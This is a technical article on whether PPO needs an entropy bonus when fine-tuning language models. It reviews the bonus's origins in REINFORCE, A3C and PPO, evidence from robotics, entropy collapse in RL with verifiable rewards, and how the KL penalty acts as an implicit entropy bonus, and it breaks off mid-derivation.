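# Whether PPO needs an entropy bonus when fine-tuning language models

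## What the entropy bonus is and where PPO got it

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that lets a system act, scores the results, and makes the choices that scored well more likely next time. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject, Lambert recalls that many early efforts started from PPO because ChatGPT's developers were known to have used a variant of it. The 2017 objective includes an optional term, the entropy bonus, which rewards the system for keeping its choices spread out. Much language-model code omits this term or multiplies it by zero.

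Researchers disagree about whether leaving out the entropy bonus hurts performance, and about how well the bonus worked before it was tried on language models. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, starts from the view that the bonus helps in games and robotics but gives weak gains or none on language models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe a "controversy" already present in the older research. The older papers mostly support Zheng and colleagues.

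### PPO on a language model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far. Each token the model generates is one action.

In each round of training, the policy samples a response to a prompt from a dataset, one token at a time, and the software records each token's probability. The response then receives a reward, usually a single number for the whole response. A separate network, the value model, predicts at every token how much reward to expect from there on. Comparing that prediction with the actual reward gives the advantage, $\hat{A}$, which estimates how much better the token did than the policy's average choice at that point. Training should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens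 with a negative advantage less likely.

Sampling is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO keeps track of the difference with a probability ratio, which starts at 1:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ the token, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The clipped objective limits how much credit the policy can collect by moving that ratio:

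$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, the objective rewards raising that probability only up to 0.12 when the token's advantage is positive, and lowering it only to 0.08 when the advantage is negative. Some later variants set the two limits separately, as $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$.

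On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other limit on the policy update, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further but doesn't bound the ratio itself. After a few passes over the batch, the software discards it, makes the updated policy the old one, and starts a new round.

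In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to give any response a score. Left alone with such a scorer, a policy tends to drift into odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charges the policy for moving away from it:

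$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x, y) - \eta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The coefficient $\eta$ scales the penalty for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Zheng and colleagues regard this KL penalty as also serving as an entropy bonus. The 2017 PPO paper also contains a KL penalty, but that one measures the distance from the previous round's policy and is an alternative to clipping.

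Full RLHF with PPO thus needs four models: the policy, reward model, reference model and value model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. A response with an above-average reward gets a positive advantage, which all its tokens share. Lambert notes that GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks, where developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks, for example, whether the final answer to a math problem is right. Such rewards are called verifiable rewards. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the clipped term contributes no gradient for that prompt.

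### What the bonus pays

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a next-token distribution with probabilities $p_i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens are equally likely.

The PPO paper's full objective adds two terms to the clipped one:

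$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L_t^{\text{VF}} + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

$L^{\text{VF}}$ is the value model's squared prediction error, which is subtracted because training should reduce it. It belongs in the same formula only if the policy and the value model share parameters; with separate networks, $c_1$ has no effect on the policy. The entropy bonus $S$ is the entropy $H$ of the policy's distribution at that point, and $c_2$ is the entropy coefficient. For an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens and $c_2 = 0.01$, the term $c_2 S$ takes the following values.

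| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Bonus at $c_2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.0080 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.0110 |

These amounts are tiny compared with the possible gain in the clipped term. Suppose the top token in the middle row has an advantage of +1 and its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.84, the edge of the clip range, while the other two shrink in proportion. The clipped term gains 0.2. Entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.54, so the bonus falls by 0.0026, nearly eighty times less. But the bonus pushes towards more entropy at every token in every batch, whereas advantages come with both signs and partly cancel. It does so even when the advantages are all zero, as in a GRPO group whose responses all earned the same reward.

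Logits are the raw scores that the model's last layer turns into probabilities, and the derivative of $H$ with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $-p_i(\ln p_i + H)$. In the middle row, this is about −0.31 for the most likely token and +0.16 and +0.15 for the others, so the bonus lowers the most likely token's logit and raises the other two. In the top row, the derivative for the most likely token is only −0.09, less than a third as strong, even though that distribution has far more entropy to regain. A fixed coefficient therefore looks better suited to slowing a loss of entropy than to reversing one.

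A language model's response contains many tokens, so their entropies have to be combined into one number. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) averages the entropy over the tokens of each response, then over responses and prompts. In his theory, Shen sums over the response, so a 1,000-token answer averaging 0.5 nats per token has an entropy of 500 nats. Entropy values and bonus coefficients are hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

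### From REINFORCE to PPO

The idea is much older than PPO. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used several variants of REINFORCE to search for the maxima of test functions. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and it raises the probability of each sampled action in proportion to the reward that followed. One variant, REINFORCE/MENT, also maximised entropy and did especially well on tasks with a more hierarchical structure, though this doesn't show that maximising entropy helps on every kind of problem.

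The entropy bonus entered deep reinforcement learning with A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel and updates one shared network from all of them. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added $\beta H$ to its objective and credited the technique to Williams and Peng. They reported that it improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on a suboptimal deterministic strategy. Their coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 for Atari and a car-racing simulator, and $10^{-4}$ for simulated robots with continuous movements. The paper gives no further evidence that the bonus improved exploration. Its plots compare optimisers, numbers of threads and learning rates, but not runs with and without the bonus. A later survey, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lists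 the entropy bonus as a typical implementation detail of A3C and repeats the same rationale.

Schulman and colleagues brought the term into PPO with a single sentence, saying that one can add it "to ensure sufficient exploration" and citing A3C and Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE. What they then did in their own experiments is more interesting than the sentence:

- On the seven robotics tasks, which ran in the physics simulator MuJoCo, they state outright that they used no entropy bonus. These are the runs that established the clipped objective, with the scores of 0.82 and −0.39. The comparison with rival algorithms on continuous control reused the same settings.
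- For a simulated humanoid that had to run, steer and get up off the ground, the table of settings has no entropy coefficient. It has a schedule for the spread of the robot's actions instead, with a standard deviation that falls from about 0.50 to 0.20 over training. Nobody needs to pay a policy for randomness when a schedule dictates the randomness.
- On 49 Atari games they used $c_2 = 0.01$, the same value as A3C, and held it constant while the learning rate and the clip range shrank towards zero.

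The paper's evidence for clipping comes from runs without the entropy bonus. Its Atari runs included the bonus, but no experiment isolates it, so the results don't show how much it contributed. A developer who drops the bonus from a language-model trainer departs from the paper's formula and its Atari setup, but not from its robotics setup.

### The evidence from games and robotics

Two later studies looked at entropy directly. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, questioned the usual explanation that the bonus helps by encouraging exploration. They argued that policy optimisation maximises a function, so a bonus can help only by making the gradient estimates less noisy or by changing the function's shape. To rule out noise, they built a 5 × 5 grid world small enough to compute the gradient exactly. The agent starts in one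 corner, with a good reward in another corner and a poorer one in a third.

Even with an exact gradient, about 25% of random starting points ended at the poorer reward. Adding an entropy term and letting it decay during training cut that share to zero. Perturbing the parameters in random directions showed that the objective was flat around the poorer solution, and that a region of bad policies separated it from the better one. With entropy in the objective, many directions from the same point led to improvement. This is good evidence that entropy can help for reasons unrelated to sampling noise, though it comes from a problem with only four actions and two places to end up. The decay matters because a permanent bonus keeps pulling the final policy away from the one that earns the most reward.

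Ahmed and colleagues tested harder problems with three simulated robots in MuJoCo. The policy draws its movements from a bell curve, whose entropy depends only on its standard deviation $\sigma$, so they fixed $\sigma$ by hand and added no bonus. On the Hopper and Walker2d robots, policies trained with more randomness ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of policies trained at $\sigma = 0.1$. They also tolerated larger learning rates, by a factor of ten at $\sigma = 1$ compared with $\sigma = 0.1$. On HalfCheetah, every setting reached a similar final reward. The researchers acknowledge that five random seeds per setting give little statistical power to detect small differences. These runs are evidence about the effects of randomness during training, but they leave open whether adding a term to the objective is the right way to get that randomness.

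Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested the entropy bonus in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a Google study that trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo robots. To compare regularisers, they trained 4,000 random configurations per robot, each with three seeds. Each configuration had no regulariser, a penalty or bonus with a fixed coefficient, or a constraint, whose coefficient adjusts automatically to keep a quantity such as entropy near a target. The fixed entropy coefficients ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003.

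They found no evidence that any regulariser helped significantly, except on HalfCheetah. There, all the constraints helped, the entropy constraint most of all, but the target value hardly mattered. They suspect the benefit came from early in training, before the coefficient had adjusted. Their formula starts the coefficient at 1, more than 300 times the largest fixed coefficient in the sweep, so HalfCheetah runs seem to have benefited from a short period of strong regularisation.

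The two studies disagree about which robots benefit. Ahmed and colleagues found that more entropy helped Hopper and Walker2d but did little for HalfCheetah, while the Google study found that regularisation helped only HalfCheetah. Part of the explanation may be the policies' starting entropy. The Google study's base configuration set the initial standard deviation to 1.0, the value Ahmed and colleagues used for a high-entropy policy, and a policy that starts with high entropy has less to gain from a bonus.

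Andrychowicz and colleagues similarly conjecture that careful initialisation of the policy ensured enough exploration to make an entropy bonus redundant, and that PPO's clipping made KL penalties between successive policies unnecessary. In the same study, shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer raised the score on the Humanoid robot by 66%.

Their result is limited as evidence about PPO's bonus. The largest coefficient they tested was 0.003, below the 0.01 used in the Atari experiments. Configurations were drawn at random, and only about 270 of the 4,000 per robot would be expected to use a fixed entropy bonus. Every task also involved continuous movements, while a language model, like an Atari player, picks from discrete options. The early evidence for discrete choices comes largely from A3C and PPO, which used the same coefficient, and neither paper varied it.

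This makes Shen's contrast between a bonus that works in games and robotics and one that fails on language models look overstated, at least for PPO. His example of a large benefit is Soft Actor-Critic, a different algorithm that learns from stored experience and adds entropy to the reward at every step. Its agent is therefore rewarded for reaching situations where it will still have choices open. PPO's term depends only on the action distribution at the current state, and there was little evidence that it helped in robotics before anyone tried it on text.

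The conjecture about initialisation is clearly relevant to language models. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to spread its probability over plausible continuations, which is about as careful an initialisation as a policy could get. But this is still a conjecture, and it concerns only the start of training. A policy that begins with ample entropy can lose it later. Zheng and colleagues cite the A3C paper on one side of the controversy and the Google study on the other. They think both can be right, because results with the bonus depend heavily on the coefficient and the details of the code.

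## Why entropy falls during training and when that does harm

The usual argument for keeping the bonus is that a language model loses most of its entropy soon after reinforcement learning begins, and then stops improving. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed both in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems with verifiable rewards, using no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800. Researchers call such an early fall to near zero "entropy collapse". These results don't yet show that the loss of entropy causes accuracy to level off, only that the two happen together.

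### The covariance rule

A language model is a softmax policy: it exponentiates each token's logit and divides by the total to get probabilities. If an update changes each logit by $\Delta z_i$, multiplying each change by the derivative of entropy for that logit and adding up gives, to first order,

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i(\ln p_i + H)\,\Delta z_i = -\text{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

The second step works because the policy's average log-probability is $-H$, so $\ln p_i + H$ is how much token $i$'s log-probability differs from the average. Entropy falls when training mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

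The training algorithm determines $\Delta z$. Under the natural policy gradient, which measures an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters, each logit moves by the step size $\eta$ times the token's advantage. This gives the form that Cui and colleagues apply to PPO-like algorithms:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\ln \pi,\ A)$$

The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit's change by the token's probability, so the second term becomes $\pi A$. Both versions assume a tabular policy, in which every token in every context has its own adjustable logit. The rule is therefore approximate in practice, because a real network shares its parameters across contexts and PPO adds clipping.

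Take the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), whose entropy is 0.802 nats, and let one token earn a reward of 1 and the others 0.

| Rewarded token | Covariance, natural gradient | Covariance, ordinary gradient | Entropy after a natural-gradient step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.31 | +0.10 | 0.770 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.818 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.817 |

Under the natural gradient, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the other two raises it. Rewarding the least likely token raises entropy about half as much as rewarding the most likely token lowers it. The ordinary gradient changes entropy in the same directions, but that ratio falls to a third.

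The three natural-gradient covariances add up to zero, so if each token were equally likely to be right, entropy would on average stay the same. It falls because a pretrained model's most probable token is right more often than chance. If each token were right as often as the model predicts, with the most probable one right 70% of the time, the average covariance would be +0.17. A good starting model will therefore lose entropy simply by learning. Cui and colleagues' measurements fit this, with higher covariance on easy prompts, where the model's confidence is a good guide, than on hard ones.

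They also checked the rule during training of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without clipping and with each whole response treated as one action. Covariance and the loss of entropy followed similar curves, and covariance stayed positive throughout. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested the more general formula, which uses $\Delta z$, on 11 training runs. They computed the covariance over the full vocabulary from the actual logit changes between successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The first-order formula holds up well, but this test doesn't cover the further step of replacing the logit changes with advantages.

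The covariance varies widely across tokens. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average of 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. This is why some later methods restrain only a few tokens instead of rewarding entropy on every token.

### The entropy–performance curve

Cui and colleagues' more striking result is a formula connecting accuracy on held-out problems, $R$, to entropy:

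$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each model and task. These two coefficients were enough to describe more than 200 measurements in a run, on both maths and code, for models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on code. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve when they trained the same model on the same data.

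Since entropy can't go below zero, the formula implies a ceiling of $b - a$. A policy whose entropy has fallen to 0.05 nats has only about $0.05a$ left to gain, however long training continues. If the policy really does gain accuracy by using up entropy, something has to keep the entropy from running out, and a bonus is the obvious candidate.

The fit alone can't establish this. Accuracy rises and entropy falls quickly at first, then both level off, and a smooth two-parameter curve will often fit two such series whether or not one drives the other. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, because experiments with other starting models or with data from another policy showed different entropy patterns.

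Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a policy can gain accuracy without the lasting loss of entropy that the curve predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems, adding an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy soon flattened. The curve's ceiling on accuracy therefore applies at most to training that does nothing to maintain entropy. The result also gives some support to the bonus, at least in this self-adjusting form.

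### Two explanations from autumn 2026

The covariance rule describes a single update. Two recent papers propose other causes for the fall in entropy, one in the objective and the other in training noise.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, blames the objective. Fan works with final answers instead of tokens: $q(a)$ is the share of a model's responses to a problem that end in answer $a$, and $a^*$ is the correct answer. A right-or-wrong reward trains the model to maximise pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, which is just $q(a^*)$. Fan rewrites it as

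$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The bracketed expression is the Brier score, a standard measure of probabilistic forecasts that is highest on average when the forecast matches the true frequencies. The last term, which Fan calls the sharpening term, is half the chance that two independent samples agree. It grows whenever the answers become more concentrated, even on a wrong answer.

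Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of problems, 70% of which have answer A and 30% answer B. It is right 58% of the time if it samples A and B in those proportions, and 70% of the time if it always answers A. Training on pass@1 therefore favours always answering A, but the model then can't solve the other 30% however many times it is sampled. Training on the Brier score alone would keep the 70–30 split, and with 16 attempts per problem the model would solve nearly all of them.

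On a single problem, though, the identity doesn't change how answers are rewarded, because its two terms reward a wrong answer by equal and opposite amounts and cancel. If the correct answer has a 15% share and the most common wrong one has 50%, the correct answer still gets an advantage of +0.85 and every wrong answer gets −0.15. Under Fan's explanation, the harm depends on parameters shared across problems. The correct answer is already the most common one on most problems, so training may teach the model a general habit of favouring its most common answer. In five models, a wrong answer was the most common on only 4% to 22% of the problems with mixed results. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites related work in which collapse spread between problems with similar meanings.

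Fan's main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 GRPO steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, pass@1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, while pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct, stayed at 83.6%. The whole gain came from fixing errors that a lower sampling temperature or a majority vote would also have fixed. Problems where the correct answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote accounted for 15.6 points of error before training and 16.8 after. This difference of about six problems is weak evidence that training suppressed minority answers. Fan's proposed remedy, which removes the sharpening term for most of training, has so far been tested only in simulations.

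Other work supports the idea that the objective matters. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, with a KL penalty, training for pass@k has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with the KL coefficient for each prompt divided by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. With $k = 8$, the penalty becomes 16 times stronger on a prompt with a 50% success rate and more than 5 times weaker on one with a 5% success rate. So the policy stays close to the reference model on prompts where it already succeeds and moves further from it on prompts where it mostly fails.

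Fan applies the covariance rule's formula to answers and uses the objective to explain why the covariance is usually positive, so the two explanations conflict less than they first seem to.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, describe a separate effect, which they call variance accumulation. They start with a model that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on all of them as if each had earned a reward of 1. Because the rewards are all equal, there is nothing to learn from them, and the covariance between log-probability and reward is zero. The parameters drift at random, with no average direction, yet expected entropy falls.

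A policy that chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61 nats. With a step size of 1, training on the likelier answer lowers entropy to 0.55, and training on the other raises it to 0.69. The policy samples the likelier answer 70% of the time, so entropy after one step averages 0.59. These small decreases add up over many rounds.

A common explanation of entropy collapse is that a policy samples its most likely responses most often and so reinforces them most often. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving every response a reward of −1, so that training would push down the most likely responses most often. Entropy still fell on average, as their theorem predicts. This is the best evidence that noise has its own effect on entropy. The evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning is less direct. Less noisy advantage estimates also slowed the loss of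 entropy there, while training reward ended up about the same.

Their theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along the path of each update. In the two-answer example, this holds only while the more likely answer has a probability below about 0.82. When the probabilities start at 0.95 and 0.05, the same calculation gives a slight average rise in entropy. The theorem therefore better explains how a spread-out policy loses entropy than how a confident policy's entropy reaches zero.

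Larger batches or better advantage estimates should help if noise causes the fall in entropy, and changing the objective should help if the objective causes it. An entropy bonus counteracts the fall in either case, but it also counteracts the part that comes from learning the right answers.

### Discarding wrong answers and discarding useful ones

A policy that solved every problem in the same words each time would have zero entropy, and on a test of correctness nobody would mind. Huang and colleagues give a formula that separates this kind of loss from the harmful kind. With right-or-wrong rewards and an accuracy of $\rho$, the entropy over whole responses is

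$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct responses and $H^{-}$ the entropy among wrong ones. The first term, $h(\rho)$, is the uncertainty about whether a response will be right, and never exceeds 0.69 nats. In their experiments, $H^{-}$ was usually several times larger than $H^{+}$. Suppose $H^{+}$ is 100 nats and $H^{-}$ is 300. Raising accuracy from 30% to 60% then cuts total entropy by a quarter, from about 241 nats to 181, without reducing the variety of correct responses. Huang and colleagues think this accounts for some of the relationship that Cui and colleagues found. If so, part of the fall in entropy in that curve comes only from wrong answers becoming less common.

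Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones should only raise pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. It therefore can't explain a fall in pass@k when $k$ is large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, across several model families and algorithms. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell, and the base model could solve some problems that the trained model no longer could.

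A much smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) shows the same crossover, with pass@1 rising 2.1 points and pass@64 falling from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop amounts to one problem in thirty, which is far too little to support the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning "sharpens" and "does not expand". Huang and colleagues saw the crossover more clearly after training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO for 20 passes through a maths training set. Without a KL penalty, the model did better on problems resembling the training set, but its pass@k collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems.

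Jin and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, so their evidence is more relevant to the bonus. Responses were more varied when entropy was higher. GRPO raised the probabilities that the model gave to both its correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence became less informative about whether a response was correct. The problem was worst with a coefficient of −0.001, which rewards the policy for losing entropy, followed by no bonus, 0.001 and 0.002. Even a small bonus had a visible benefit here, though it was to calibration.

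They found no general rule relating entropy to accuracy. Over the course of training, entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five maths benchmarks, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.59. Its correlation with average accuracy ranged from +0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a coding benchmark. Entropy and accuracy both drift during training, so these correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other, but their inconsistency makes entropy a poor gauge of how well a run is going.

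### High accuracy with almost no entropy

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* most directly challenges the idea that low entropy means poor performance. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems with verifiable rewards, using GRPO and five variants. The methods' final accuracy rankings didn't follow their entropy rankings, and the most accurate method varied with model size and benchmark. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but still scored 61.0% on MATH500 with the 3B model and 71.0% with the 7B model.

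They also sorted valid correct responses by mathematical strategy and calculated how much of the model's original range of strategies remained. The table below includes EP-GRPO, a variant that uses entropy to adjust the advantages. Each cell gives the 3B result, then the 7B result, in per cent.

| Model | MATH500, single answer | MATH500, pass@64 | Range of strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 / 36.0 | 92.8 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 |
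| GRPO | 63.8 / 71.8 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 89.6 |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4 / 73.2 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 99.9 / 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 / 71.0 | 85.6 / 89.6 | 83.7 / 85.9 |

Despite its low entropy, GTPO scored less than three points below GRPO when given a single attempt. With 64 attempts (pass@64), it scored 7.2 and 5.2 points below the untrained model at the two model sizes, and it had the narrowest range of strategies at both. Plain GRPO lost almost nothing on pass@64, so leaving out the entropy bonus doesn't necessarily reduce coverage. Trained models with a wider range of strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only six methods at one size and five at the other. Yu and colleagues used one random seed and one model family, so small differences in the table may be noise.

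Wrong responses also had higher entropy per token than correct ones in all 12 final models compared. The difference remained when the comparison was restricted to problems that the model solved only some of the time, and was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. An ordinary entropy bonus rewards entropy wherever it occurs, so it also rewards preserving the uncertainty in failed attempts.

### Lowering entropy on purpose

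Several 2025 papers report that lowering entropy, the opposite of what a bonus does, improved reasoning. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to minimise its own entropy on a single maths problem, with no reward and no answer key. Ten steps raised its MATH500 score from 53.0% to 78.8%, about the level other teams had reached with reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used low entropy as the only reward and reports gains on five benchmarks, across several model families. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes one method by Agarwal and colleagues that reduced entropy only while the model was answering, without changing its parameters.

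None of these methods tells the model anything about which answers are correct. They can help only if the model already tends to favour correct answers, and their limits bear this out:

- Gao and colleagues found that average performance peaked at around step 10 and then declined, even as entropy kept falling. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, gained less than one point. A model that had already been through reinforcement learning dropped from 44.1% to 39.1%. Results could also differ by a factor of two between random seeds.
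- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained three Qwen models with GRPO, a small KL penalty and rewards for confidence. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases to below its starting point. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and models that had already had instruction training gained little.
- He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with every reward they tried that came from the model's own confidence or agreement between its samples. These rewards sharpened the model's initial preferences, which worked when its confidence matched correctness and failed badly when it didn't.

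Entropy minimisation thus shows that a base model starts with some entropy it performs better without, such as uncertainty about the answer format, but not that entropy is useless later on. As entropy fell in Zhang and colleagues' runs, words such as "but", "wait" and "because" became rarer. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) links high entropy to the turning points in an argument that such words mark, to self-checking and to solutions that the model rarely tries. The policy may lose these behaviours if entropy keeps falling after the superfluous part has gone, though both findings are correlations.

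Changing how a model picks tokens can provide much of the benefit of a concentrated distribution without training for it. On five test sets, Fan's GRPO-trained model, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, scored within about a point of the untrained model, which always picked its most likely token. A developer can sharpen the distribution this way at inference and undo the change at any time. But if training has made a solution too rare to sample, lowering the temperature can't bring it back, and raising the temperature brings back errors as well.

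Such rarity matters most during training. If each response has a 10% chance of being correct, a GRPO group of eight will contain at least one correct response 57% of the time. At 1% this drops to 8%, and at 0.1% to less than 1%. A group with no correct response provides nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training stays within what the base model can already solve, and proposes a curriculum as the remedy. An entropy bonus could at best keep rare solutions from becoming too unlikely to sample, and only if it preserves entropy in the choices that lead to them.

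## How the KL penalty already acts as an entropy bonus

The KL penalty in RLHF already resists the loss of entropy, and this is the main argument for leaving out the bonus. With $\beta$ as the penalty's coefficient, expanding the definition of KL divergence gives

$$-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\sum_i \pi_i\,(\ln \pi_i - \ln \pi_{\text{ref},i}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

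The first term on the right is an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$. The second is $\beta$ times the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's outputs, so it rewards text that the reference model is likely to produce. With $\beta = 0.05$, the entropy bonus has a coefficient five times the 0.01 used in PPO's Atari experiments, though the two are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale and the software adds up entropy the same way.

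In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) split the penalty this way for a chatbot that learned from recorded conversations. They wanted the reference term to keep its replies realistic, and the entropy term to stop it from repeating a few dull ones, a known failing of dialogue systems. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty when they trained models with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. They included it because it "acts as an entropy bonus", encouraging exploration and deterring collapse onto a single mode, and because it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model has already seen.

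The table shows both parts of the penalty for a reference distribution of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | Entropy | Average $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Sum ($-$KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | −1.42 | −0.32 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.80 | −1.97 | −1.17 |

The KL term penalizes the uniform policy even though it has the most entropy. The policy in the last row has the same entropy as the reference model, so an entropy bonus would reward both equally. However, its KL penalty is the largest because it assigns high probability to the token that the reference model rarely produces.

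When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the KL penalty has zero gradient. An entropy bonus pushes entropy up from the first step. Both terms counteract entropy loss during training, but only the bonus pushes entropy above its starting level.

### The two optimal policies

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. Define

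$$\pi^*_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref},i}\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \pi_{\text{ref},j}\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r_i = \beta\ln\pi^*_i - \beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref},i} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

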